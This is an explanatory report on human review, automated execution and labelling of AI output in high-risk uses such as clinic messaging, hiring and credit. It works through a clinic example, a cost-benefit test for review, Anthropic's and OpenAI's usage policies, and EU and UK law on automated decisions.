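# Human review, automated execution and labelling of AI output in high-risk uses

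## What review, co-creation, automated execution and labels are

Human review of AI output means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced and can correct it or stop it. Labelling means telling people that AI had a part in what they read, see or hear. Both practices respond to the same fact: AI systems now draft medical replies, legal papers and loan decisions, and make purchases, and some of what they produce is wrong. The mistakes matter most in high-risk uses, meaning uses that can affect a person's health, legal rights, money, job, housing or access to services. (The EU's AI Act also has a legal class called "high-risk", with boundaries of its own.)

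Two parties make most of the choices. The provider is the company that makes an AI system available. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system on or for other people. Americans also call doctors "providers", but in the AI sense the provider is the software company and the doctor's clinic is the deployer.

### One clinic, four set-ups

Many clinics receive more patient messages than their doctors can comfortably answer. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Some clinics already use software that drafts the replies, as described in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026). Suppose a patient writes that his new blood pressure tablets make him dizzy and asks whether he should stop taking them. The clinic's AI system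 can read his message and his record and write an answer. What happens next depends on how the clinic has set up the system.

In the first set-up, the doctor writes with the AI's help. She asks it for the usual side effects of the drug, keeps one of the paragraphs it suggests, rejects another because she remembers that this patient fell last winter, and ends up with advice that is her own. This is co-creation, in which a person and an AI system work on an output together and the person's judgement shapes the result. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), which is mainly about authorship, similarly describes the system as proposing material and the person as evaluating, reshaping or discarding it. Who typed more of the words does not determine whether the output is co-created.

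In the second set-up, the AI writes the whole reply and the doctor approves it before it is sent. Done properly, this is prior review, which means that a competent person examines an AI output, with the power to change or reject it, before it reaches anyone or takes effect. A receptionist who cannot judge advice about a dose is not competent to review it. A doctor whose screen offers only a "send" button has no power to change the draft. A doctor who presses "send" without reading has not examined the draft, although the clinic's records may look the same as if she had.

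In the third set-up, the AI sends each reply immediately, and on Friday a doctor reads one in twenty of the week's messages. This is automated execution, in which an AI output takes effect without a person judging it first. In other fields, the output might be a court filing or a payment. The Friday check is still useful because a doctor who finds bad advice can ring the patient and get the system changed, but the patient may already have acted on the advice.

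In the fourth set-up, the AI sends its answers and nobody checks them. This is also automated execution, and for the patient with the dizzy spells it is the same as the third set-up on the day he gets his answer. But the clinic loses its chance to find out how often the answers are wrong. People in the industry are openly discussing this kind of arrangement. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported that a wearables executive talked at a health care conference about "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

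The same software could be used in all four set-ups. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a system is designed to run without the user, and argues that developers can choose this separately from the system's capability. They can make a very capable system ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on simple jobs. The paper ranks systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The doctor is roughly a collaborator in the first set-up and an approver in the second. A clinic that buys a better model therefore still has to decide whether a doctor should read the replies.

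### When the system does more than write

Suppose the clinic's system also books the patient a blood test, moves his appointment forward and sends a prescription request to the pharmacy. It is now an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out several steps by itself with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term and noted that even leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as getting tasks done independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic describes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Much of the disagreement about whether a product "is an agent" is about words, and a designer does better to list what the product can do without asking.

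With an agent, the clinic has more points at which a person can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the clinic, the system estimates that the tablets are causing the dizziness (prediction) and suggests a lower dose (recommendation). A person or a system chooses that dose (decision), and the request goes to the pharmacy (execution). A doctor could step in between any two of these stages. If she approves only the wording of the message to the patient, she has done prior review of the message, but the prescription change is still automated execution.

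### "In the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop"

Companies, regulators and researchers often describe these arrangements by where a human stands relative to a "loop", as in "human in the loop". These phrases are less precise than they sound.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest account. It replaces the picture of a loop with a causal test of whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. The doctor in the first two set-ups is a gate. A compulsory sign-off also counts as a gate, however routine it has become.

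A small change in the software can turn prior review into automated execution. This would happen if the clinic kept its approval screen but added a timer, so that a draft went out after ten minutes unless the doctor stopped it. The screen would look almost the same, but any reply she was too busy with a patient to reach in time would go out unread.

Baum and Laux also divide the person on the loop by timing:

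- Someone watching live can stop the particular reply that is about to go wrong.
- Someone who reads a sample on Friday can only improve later replies.
- Someone who sets limits in advance, for instance by barring the system from answering any message about chest pain, shapes what it may do without seeing individual replies at all.

The distinction does not depend on how many hours pass. If the clinic holds all of the night's drafts until a doctor has gone through them at eight in the morning, she can still protect every patient who wrote during the night. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within human oversight, its general term for deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who watches the system's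 performance over many cases and eventually retrains it is doing systemic oversight.

"Over the loop" is the least settled of the phrases. Darapaneni and colleagues use it for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and "on the loop" for one who monitors the system and deals with exceptions. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, uses both phrases for a supervisor who can take control when something unexpected happens. A company that promises a human over the loop might therefore mean a doctor watching replies as they go out, or a manager checking a performance chart once a month. The PDPC framework reserves "out of the loop" for systems that run with no option of human override. "In command", an EU term from 2019, means that people have ultimate authority over the system, according to *AI and Human Oversight*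 (2025).

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because different fields have used it for different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people now use the phrase mainly to make AI systems sound safe, much as companies use green language to sound clean. They have a point, since under Baum and Laux's definition a doctor who approves every draft unread is still in the loop. It is more informative to ask what the person does, when she does it, and whether she can stop a particular reply.

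One product can also need different levels of human control for different tasks. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. A clinic might likewise require human approval for anything about medicines but let the system send appointment reminders without approval.

### What can go wrong with a reviewer

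Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A doctor who has approved two hundred sound drafts may well approve the next one without noticing that it gives the wrong dose.

Approval fatigue, a related problem, is the decline in attention when a person has to approve too many actions. A clinic can check whether a reviewer is missing errors by adding seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted on purpose, to the queue. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. If the clinic plants twenty wrong drafts and the doctor stops fourteen, her detection rate on those drafts is 70%.

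### Four things called labels

When nobody at the clinic reads a reply, the patient is the last person who could spot a mistake in it. Companies that offer AI chat services already rely on users in this way, telling them that the system can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This warning is one of at least four kinds of label, which are meant for different people.

| Label | What it is | Whom it is for | In the clinic |
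|---|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | A statement that the user is dealing with an AI system and not a person | The person in the conversation | A line at the top of the chat window |
| Content label | A visible or audible statement that AI made or altered a text, image, sound or video | Anyone who comes across the content, including people who never used the system | A line under the reply, still there when the patient forwards it to his daughter |
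| Decision notice | A statement to a person that AI played a part in advice they received or a decision about them | The person affected, who may never have dealt with the system | A sentence in the letter refusing an urgent appointment |
| Machine-readable mark | A watermark or metadata that software can detect and people normally cannot see | Platforms, detection tools and investigators | Data attached to a generated picture in a leaflet |

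A product may need one of these disclosures but not another. In the second set-up, an identity notice would be false because the patient is corresponding with a doctor, but a content label on the reply would be true.

Unlike the other labels, a machine-readable mark is of no use to the patient until someone reads it with software and puts the result into words. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes a shift in European policy from labels as simple notices to users towards labels as provenance data, a record of which system made something, when, and how it was altered. Such data helps a platform sort millions of images, but it is much less useful for judging a single reply because, as Germani and Spitale explain, a watermark records which model the content came from and cannot show how much a person contributed. A detector might flag a draft that the doctor had checked line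 by line and miss one that she had heavily rewritten.

### Honesty about origin and protection from harm

People want labels for two reasons, which they tend to confuse: to let the patient know that a machine wrote to him, and to protect him from being harmed by a bad answer. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for images on social media, calling the first kind of label process-based and the second harm-based. A process-based label can apply to everything AI makes, and its designers may be content if it informs people without changing what they do. A harm-based label goes only on content likely to mislead, and its designers want people to believe and share that content less.

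The two differ because AI origin and error are different properties. David Rand, who co-wrote that work, told MIT Sloan that much AI-made content isn't misleading and that much misleading content is made without AI. For example, the clinic's system may produce correct output about the tablets, while a tired doctor may make a mistake.

Suppose the clinic prints "AI wrote this message" under every automated reply. If patients read and understand the label, the clinic has been honest with them, but it is much less clear that the label protects them. It appears under both right and wrong answers, so patients can't use it to tell which they have received. It may also make them warier of every reply, and a patient is worse off if the warning leads him to ignore correct advice to keep taking his tablets. A label meant to protect patients would have to be more specific, perhaps "This reply concerns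 a change of medicine. Call the clinic before you act on it." To test that label, the clinic would need to check whether patients who received wrong advice called and whether those who received right advice still followed it.

Evidence about labels therefore needs sorting by purpose. If readers in an experiment notice a label but behave exactly as before, the result counts as evidence that labels can be an honest disclosure, but also as evidence against relying on them for protection.

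### The questions a designer has to settle

The clinic first has to decide which replies a doctor must approve and which can safely be sent without approval. When a doctor does take part, the clinic must be able to tell whether her judgement shaped the reply or she only signed it. It then has to build a check that catches errors, measure how many the check catches, and work out what evidence would justify relaxing it. If the system can also book, order and pay, somebody must choose which of these actions need a person's approval first. The clinic must also find out when replies need a label, which depends partly on the law, what the label should say, and whether patients who read it are any safer.

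## Deciding which outputs a person must approve first

A doctor at the clinic needs to read the reply about the dizzy patient's tablets before it goes out. But if doctors had to approve everything the system produces, they would spend part of each day on appointment reminders and have less attention left for that reply. So the clinic has to sort its outputs, and it can do most of this sorting with five questions. They work best in the order below, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

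### Five questions

The first question is whether the output can harm an identifiable person. The reply about the tablets can, since one patient will read it and may act on it. A chart of last month's message volumes, made for the practice manager, probably can't. But an output can be unsafe even when nobody knows in advance whom it will harm. For example, a leaflet that gives the wrong dose could harm anyone who picks it up.

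Whether a person must approve an output first also depends on whether the harm can be undone. If the system books the wrong blood test, the clinic can cancel it. But if the patient stops his tablets and has a stroke, a later correction can't undo the stroke. Financial harm is somewhere in between, because a clinic can refund an overcharge, but the refund may come too late for a patient who has already missed his rent.

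Whether a person must approve an output first depends partly on whether anyone would notice an error in time. A patient who gets a reminder for a Sunday, when the clinic is shut, will probably ring to check. If he asks about his dose, however, he can't tell that the advice is wrong, because he doesn't know the right dose. Wrong rejections are especially hard to spot. If software misreads a job applicant's CV and ranks her 400th, she never learns of the mistake, and neither does the employer, who never meets her.

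How often the system is wrong matters only at this stage. To find out, doctors have to check a few hundred drafts of each kind. A single error rate for the whole system isn't much use, because software that is reliable about opening hours may be unreliable about drug interactions.

The last factor is the harm a delay could cause. Waiting overnight for a doctor to approve a reply would inconvenience someone asking about a travel vaccine but could endanger someone describing chest pain. For chest pain, it is better for the clinic to immediately send a fixed text telling the patient to call an ambulance, which a doctor can approve once, in advance.

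### Putting the answers into numbers

These answers can be combined into one inequality. Let p be the chance that an output contains a serious error, and H the harm the error does if the output is released. Without review, the expected harm per output is p·H. A reviewer who catches a fraction d of these errors reduces it to p·(1−d)·H.

Review also adds two costs. One is c, the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. The other exists because reviewers sometimes make a correct output worse, for example by deleting a warning that the patient needed. If the reviewer spoils a share f of the correct outputs, and each spoiled output causes a loss S, this costs (1−p)·f·S on average. Review is worth having when the harm without it exceeds the remaining harm plus the new costs:

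p·H > p·(1−d)·H + c + (1−p)·f·S

which simplifies to

**p·d·H > c + (1−p)·f·S**

The left side is the harm that review prevents. H should be the harm that remains after people later in the process have had a chance to catch the mistake, so H is small for an error that the patient would spot himself.

The figures below for two of the clinic's outputs are invented, and f is set to zero for now. To calculate the review costs, we assume that a doctor's time costs $120 an hour and that she needs two minutes to review a clinical reply and ten seconds to review a reminder.

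| | Clinical reply | Appointment reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harm from an error (H) | $3,000 | $20 |
| Detection rate (d) | one third | one third |
| Harm prevented per output (p·d·H) | $20 | about 3 cents |
| Cost of review (c) | $4 | about 33 cents |

The doctor should read the reply but not the reminder. Having a receptionist on $24 an hour read the reminder instead hardly changes this, because 3 cents pays for about five seconds of her time.

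The result for the clinical reply doesn't depend much on the exact figures. With the other figures fixed, review is still worth its cost if the doctor catches only one wrong draft in ten, and it breaks even at about one in fifteen. The clinic would also break even if the harm from an error fell to $600, or if the error rate fell to 0.4%. A designer shouldn't assume that reviewers are attentive before measuring how many errors they catch, even if a doctor may find a detection rate of one third insulting.

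Two other figures could overturn the result more easily. If a spoiled reply costs the patient $500, review is no longer worthwhile once the doctor spoils about one correct draft in thirty, a plausible rate for someone hurrying through a queue. And if waiting for approval costs the average patient more than $16, the clinic is better off without this review step and should look for a faster reviewer or stop letting the system answer such messages.

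### Where the calculation fails

An average harm of $3,000 per error could mean that every wrong reply costs about that much, or that one in a thousand costs $3 million because somebody dies. The inequality gives the same result in both cases, but few clinics would consider them equal.

The error rate is also an average. A clinic might stop reviewing clinical replies because their error rate of 0.3% is below the break-even point. But the rate could be about 0.1% for most patients and 2% for the one in ten who write in a second language. Those patients would then lose a review that was worth $20 a message for them. Running the calculation separately for each group would prevent this.

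H has to include the losses of people other than the organization that pays for the review, such as a clinic's patients or an employer's job applicants. An employer loses almost nothing when its software wrongly rejects one good applicant out of hundreds, so an employer who counts only its own losses will conclude that review is a waste of money.

The error rate p and the detection rate d are also linked. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for human oversight, argues that a person's ability to overrule an AI system "decays precisely when the system is good". Suppose a better model cuts the clinic's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the doctor catches one mistake in six instead of one in three because she now rarely sees one. The value of her review drops from $20 a reply to $2.50, which is less than the review costs. A designer who updated only p would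 value the review at $5 a reply and keep it.

The inequality fails most seriously where rights are involved. Nobody calculates whether a particular tenant's hearing is worthwhile before granting it. Likewise, if the law entitles a person to have a human decide, as European data-protection law does for some automated decisions, she keeps that entitlement even when the calculation favours skipping review. The same is true of a right not to suffer discrimination. The sensible procedure is to send outputs that affect such rights to a person and use the inequality for everything else.

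### A worked classification: Anthropic's eleven areas

A designer doesn't have to start this sorting from nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets rules for everyone who builds on them, and the version in force since 12 November 2026 is unusually specific. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must review a "High-risk AI Recommendation" before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The policy lists eleven areas, shortened here. (Separate rules cover machines that could injure people.)

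| Area | Outputs that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice to one person on rights, liability or a specific matter; documents to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis; starting, stopping or changing a treatment or dose; interpreting one person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments; personal tax advice and tax returns |
| Credit | Granting, refusing, sizing or closing a loan; credit scores used for that |
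| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim or coverage; cancelling a policy |
| Housing | Accepting, refusing or ranking applicants; eviction and foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening and ranking candidates; hiring, pay, shifts, appraisal, dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams, apart from multiple-choice tests; licences; misconduct findings |
| Healthcare access | Triage and waiting-list priority; eligibility for a treatment or programme, or ending it |
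| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amount, suspension and termination |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

The legal, medical and finance entries mainly cover advice, which does harm when somebody relies on it, while the other eight mainly cover decisions, which do harm whether or not the person affected believes them. Criminal justice is missing because Anthropic bans that use even with human review.

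Ranking appears in several entries, and it can exclude people before anyone reviews their case. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical hiring system. The software extracts information from each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. Staff then make the final decision. If they read only the top 20 of 400 applications, the software has rejected the other 380 people. Anthropic's list covers screening and rejecting candidates as well as hiring them, so on its plain wording, reviewing only the shortlist is not enough.

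### What counts as review, and by whom

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone who has the training or experience to evaluate the output in its field, and who holds a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. An experienced hiring manager can therefore review a ranking of candidates without a certificate. But the engineer who built the clinic's system can't approve a change of dose, however well she understands the model.

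The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, and remains responsible for whether it is accurate and appropriate. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully" or set a minimum reading time or error-detection rate, so the designer has to supply a standard. A bare "send" button plainly fails the test because the reviewer cannot change the draft. A doctor who can edit every draft but spends two seconds on each is competent, has the power to intervene, and is responsible for the result, yet it would be odd to call her review meaningful.

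### What the exclusions leave out

Anthropic also lists work that is related to these areas but needs no review. Applied to the clinic, the classification looks roughly like this:

| Clinic output | How the policy treats it | Review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply on whether to stop the tablets | Medical recommendation | Yes |
| Moving a patient up the waiting list | Healthcare access | Yes |
| Leaflet on how blood pressure tablets work | General information | No |
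| Summary of the patient's record, for the doctor | Internal drafting | No |
| Plain-language version of advice the cardiologist has given | Explaining existing advice | No, unless it adds new advice |
| Sending a prescription request the doctor has decided on | Carrying out a decision already made | No |
| Appointment reminder | Business operation | No |

Most of this agrees with the inequality. The difficulties are at the edges.

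General information can easily become a recommendation. "These tablets can cause dizziness" is general information, but "Your dizziness is probably from the tablets" interprets one person's symptoms. A chatbot that the clinic set up to explain medicines will move from the first to the second as soon as a patient mentions how he feels, which patients often do. Classifying the product once is therefore not enough. The software has to detect the change during the conversation and pass the question to a doctor.

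A clinic that exempts internal drafting from prior approval because a qualified person checks the final advice should at least give that person the original record to check against. Suppose the AI's summary of a patient's record omits his fall last winter. A doctor who sees only the summary may approve a draft reply that fits it, because nothing in front of her shows the omission.

The exclusion for carrying out decisions also covers applying a fixed rule when the model makes no judgement about the individual. A clinic could have its system remove every patient who has missed three appointments, and Anthropic would not require review of each removal, even though the patient loses their doctor. The exclusion makes some sense because a person chose the rule and applying it is simple, but the clinic should still check that its records of missed appointments are correct.

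Anthropic's rules protect individuals who receive advice or are the subject of decisions, so they don't require review of a leaflet addressed to everyone. By the inequality, though, the leaflet is worth reviewing. If 5,000 patients will read it and a doctor spends an hour checking it, the review costs 2.4 cents per reader. Designers should therefore consider whether review is worthwhile even when the rules don't require it.

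### How Anthropic's line has moved

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions about individuals' credit, jobs and housing. It required review only from businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice. A qualified professional in the field had to review any content these businesses provided.

The next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), dropped the ban and put credit, jobs and housing on a list of seven high-risk areas in which a professional had to review advice and decisions affecting individuals. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that these areas have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. How much the change relaxed the rules depends on the reviewer. A loan decision she really judges isn't automated, so the 2023 ban wouldn't have covered it, but if she approves every output without judging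 it, the 2024 rules in practice allow what the company had previously banned.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the requirements apply to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. This left it unclear whether the requirements covered hiring tools, since employment was a high-risk area but a ranking of candidates goes to an employer. The 2026 wording is clearer because it makes the requirements depend on whether an individual receives the advice or is the subject of the decision.

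Anthropic's latest revision keeps the basic high-risk duties but changes which uses they cover. The company presents it mostly as clarification, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports its position that the duties haven't changed. Automatically generated content published for outside readers is no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A news site that publishes Claude's articles without anyone reading them first would have needed a reviewer under the old list but doesn't under the new one, although Anthropic's bans on deception and disinformation still apply.

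### OpenAI's shorter rule

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and from offering others tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The previous version referred to high-stakes "decisions". The current one refers to actions, which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. This change matters for agents because an AI system that files a court document has made a submission, even if it may not have made a decision.

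OpenAI names twelve areas as examples, including critical infrastructure and product safety components, which aren't on Anthropic's list of recommendations. It is much vaguer about the review itself. It doesn't define review or list exclusions, and it says what the reviewer must know only for licensed advice. "Appropriate involvement" might mean that a lawyer reads every answer, or that she helped design the system and reads a sample each month. Anthropic's rule would not allow the second arrangement for advice to an individual.

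A business that uses both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for the same product has to meet the stricter rule on each point, which means using Anthropic's definition of a qualified reviewer and OpenAI's broader list of actions. Both companies' rules are terms of service, and the penalty for breaking them is losing access to the model, not a fine. Neither company requires customers to show that their reviewers catch errors.

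### Should a "yes" go through without review?

Anthropic waives human review, where the law permits, for four kinds of recommendation that are wholly favourable to the individual:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

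A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. The 2023 and 2024 versions had no such waiver.

Waiving human review when a system recommends approval lets applicants get a decision sooner. A person waiting for an operation or for money to live on loses something with every day of delay, and usually loses much less from a mistaken approval than from a mistaken refusal. The waiver also gives reviewers more time for the other cases. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its system recommends approving 800, reviewers who handle only the other 200 can spend five times as long on each.

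But wrongly granted care and benefits also do harm. How much this objection weighs differs across the four cases.

The case for having a person review an approval first is fairly weak when a clinician has ordered the care. A qualified person has already judged that the patient needs the treatment, and the insurer is deciding whether to pay. The patient does lose a second check against unnecessary treatment, which is partly how insurers defend prior authorisation. Paying a claim is usually harmless to the claimant too. But if a motor insurer pays a claim and records the driver as being at fault, her premium may rise the next year, so the decision may not be wholly favourable to her.

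Public benefits are a harder case because agencies commonly reclaim overpayments, so a mistaken grant can leave someone owing money they have already spent. People appeal against wrong refusals, but a wrongly approved claimant usually doesn't know there is a problem, so nobody is likely to catch the mistake early, and the debt grows every month. Even so, prior review may not be the answer. Suppose 1% of grants are wrong, each wrong grant causes the claimant $600 of harm, and a caseworker catches a third of them. Review then prevents $2 of harm per grant on average, which wouldn't pay for two minutes of the caseworker's time, let alone justify making people with no income wait a fortnight. Checking a sample of grants soon after payment would limit the debts without delaying anyone's money.

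The objection is strongest where a grant decides what kind of care a person gets.

Anthropic's waiver of human review covers eligibility for a programme that treats patients at home instead of on a hospital ward, and doesn't require that a clinician has ordered it. If 1% of admissions to the programme are wrong and each wrong one does $20,000 of harm, a reviewer who catches a third of them prevents about $67 of harm per patient, far more than she costs. A clinic would do better with a narrower waiver that lets an approval skip review only if it pays for something a qualified person has already ordered, or if the clinic can reverse it without hurting the patient.

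Waiting-list priority is rightly not among the four cases. Moving one patient up moves another down, so no such decision is favourable to everyone it affects.

### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell customers that their policies don't replace the law. In the EU, the main provisions are Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which apply to systems the Act classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit assessment and education. The list differs from Anthropic's. It covers AI that assists courts, for instance, but not a chatbot that advises a tenant about his lease.

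Article 14 requires providers, in Bauer's summary, to build the system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and overrule it or switch it off. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A company that builds a hiring product on another company's general-purpose model carries the provider's duties, as Punzi and colleagues explain, and may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker.

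None of this creates a general duty to approve each output first. In Bauer's reading, a human must be able to override the system but need not be present for every decision. An employer whose system acts unless someone stops it could satisfy Article 14 and still break Anthropic's rule, which requires review before the decision takes effect.

Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, a provider also can't take a system out of the high-risk class by placing a reviewer between it and the decision if that person can't in fact overturn the output. The problem, he points out, is that a regulator can easily see that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but it's harder to see whether that person would overrule the system.

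These duties do not yet apply to Annex III systems. An amending regulation moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Bauer gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Until then, he argues, contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human behind an AI product is a real safeguard.

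Some American states have their own rules in narrower fields. California's Senate Bill 1120 requires a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as not medically necessary. Like Anthropic's waiver, the law focuses on unfavourable decisions.

Illinois limited AI therapy in 2025. Anthropic's policy would allow a business to use Claude in treating a mental health condition if a qualified person reviewed each recommendation, but the product could still be unlawful in Illinois. A designer of such a product should read the current statute before choosing a review step.

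## Telling co-creation from automated execution

Suppose the clinic now requires a doctor to approve every reply about medicines. Its log doesn't show whether she considered a reply or approved it just to clear her queue, so somebody has to look at how she works.

### Five questions about a workflow

1. Did the person form a view of their own? A doctor who has already decided that the patient should halve his dose will notice a draft that tells him to stop. If she reads the draft first, she is mostly checking whether it sounds reasonable, and AI drafts nearly always do.
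2. Did they see the underlying facts? The doctor needs the record itself, or at least the parts that bear on the answer, and not only the AI's summary of it.
3. Did they have the time and authority to decide otherwise? If rejecting a draft means writing a new one after hours, the doctor has less authority than the clinic's policy gives her.
4. Do their changes alter the substance? Changing "stop" to "halve" does. Changing "Hi" to "Dear Mr Khan" doesn't. A change is substantive if the reader would act differently because of it, or if it affects his rights or his money.
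5. Whose act triggers the effect? If the reply goes out unless the doctor stops it, the software triggers it.

A log can show who triggered an action, which mainly helps to settle who is responsible, but it reveals little about judgement. If the doctor pressed "send" but had no view of her own, had not seen the record or had no time to disagree, the reply is automated execution, even though it could not have gone out without her.

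If the doctor had all of these, the question about substance separates co-creation from prior review. In co-creation her judgement shapes the content, while in prior review it may only decide whether the content goes out. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) similarly distinguishes who starts a task, who oversees it and who has the final say. Who starts the task matters least here, because a doctor can still shape the content by reworking a draft she didn't request.

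### Three workflows

In the first workflow, a doctor writes to the housing office for a patient who needs a ground-floor flat. She gives the AI her findings and gets a draft, then strikes out a claim that he can't climb stairs, because he can climb them slowly. In later rounds she adds his fall and shortens the letter. In the second workflow, she sends a reply about tablets exactly as the AI wrote it. In the third, the software proposes refusing fifty requests for physiotherapy, and after a minute she accepts all the refusals by ticking "approve all".

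| | Letter edited over several rounds | Reply sent unchanged | Fifty refusals approved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of her own? | Yes | The log can't show it | No |
| Underlying facts? | Yes, she examined him | Only if she opened the record | No, she saw a list of names |
| Time and authority? | Yes | Depends on her queue | Authority, but about a second each |
| Changes of substance? | Yes | None | None |
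| Whose act triggers it? | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Result | Co-creation | Prior review or automated execution | Automated execution |

The number of rounds proves little by itself. Suppose the doctor had asked the AI three times to make the letter stronger and had corrected only the spelling. The AI might have moved from "finds stairs difficult" to "cannot climb stairs" without her noticing, and the claim that wins the flat would then be the machine's. (Whether editing removes a duty to label the letter is a separate question, with its own EU rules.)

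An unchanged draft also doesn't prove that the doctor failed to judge it. She may have read the record, settled on half the dose and found that the draft recommended exactly that. One reply can't show whether she is judging the drafts, but a few hundred can. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, 500 drafts will contain about ten, and the chance that they contain none is about one in 24,000. A doctor who hasn't changed the substance of any of the 500 has almost certainly let wrong advice through, unless the clinic has badly overestimated the error rate.

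Approving a batch is reasonable when one decision covers every item. A doctor can decide once that every patient over 65 should get a flu-jab invitation, and then release 2,000 invitations. The physiotherapy refusals need separate decisions because each depends on one patient's condition.

### How the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan can. An organisation may still automate such a decision when a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a human intervene.

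Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, companies are tempted to add a person and declare that it no longer applies. In guidance adopted in 2018, European data-protection regulators wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements closely match the questions above about facts and authority.

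The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant under these rules, and the bank couldn't explain it.

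The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so the ruling leaves open what happens when a score determines the outcome in, say, two thirds of cases. A company that sells rankings of job applicants should find out how often employers depart from them. If they almost never do, a court may treat the ranking as the decision, even if the contract leaves the final decision to the employer.

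Similarly, under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means evaluating a person's characteristics by automated means. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. On the plain wording, a manager who only hears complaints afterwards has no part in taking the decision.

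The same Act gives British organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided they inform people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information, but for other decisions companies now have less reason to present an automated decision as a human one.

Unlike Article 22, which applies depending on what the person does, the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to the use its provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement therefore "has no effect" on whether a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. This goes further than Bauer's summary, since a system stays in the high-risk class even if a reviewer can overturn everything it produces.

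A provider can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment, and doesn't profile people. The role of the person using the system may help to show this, but it isn't enough on its own. In the Commission's example, software that finds the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer may count as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome does not, however carefully the officer reads the recommendation. Scoring or ranking material for the officer generally isn't a narrow procedural task.

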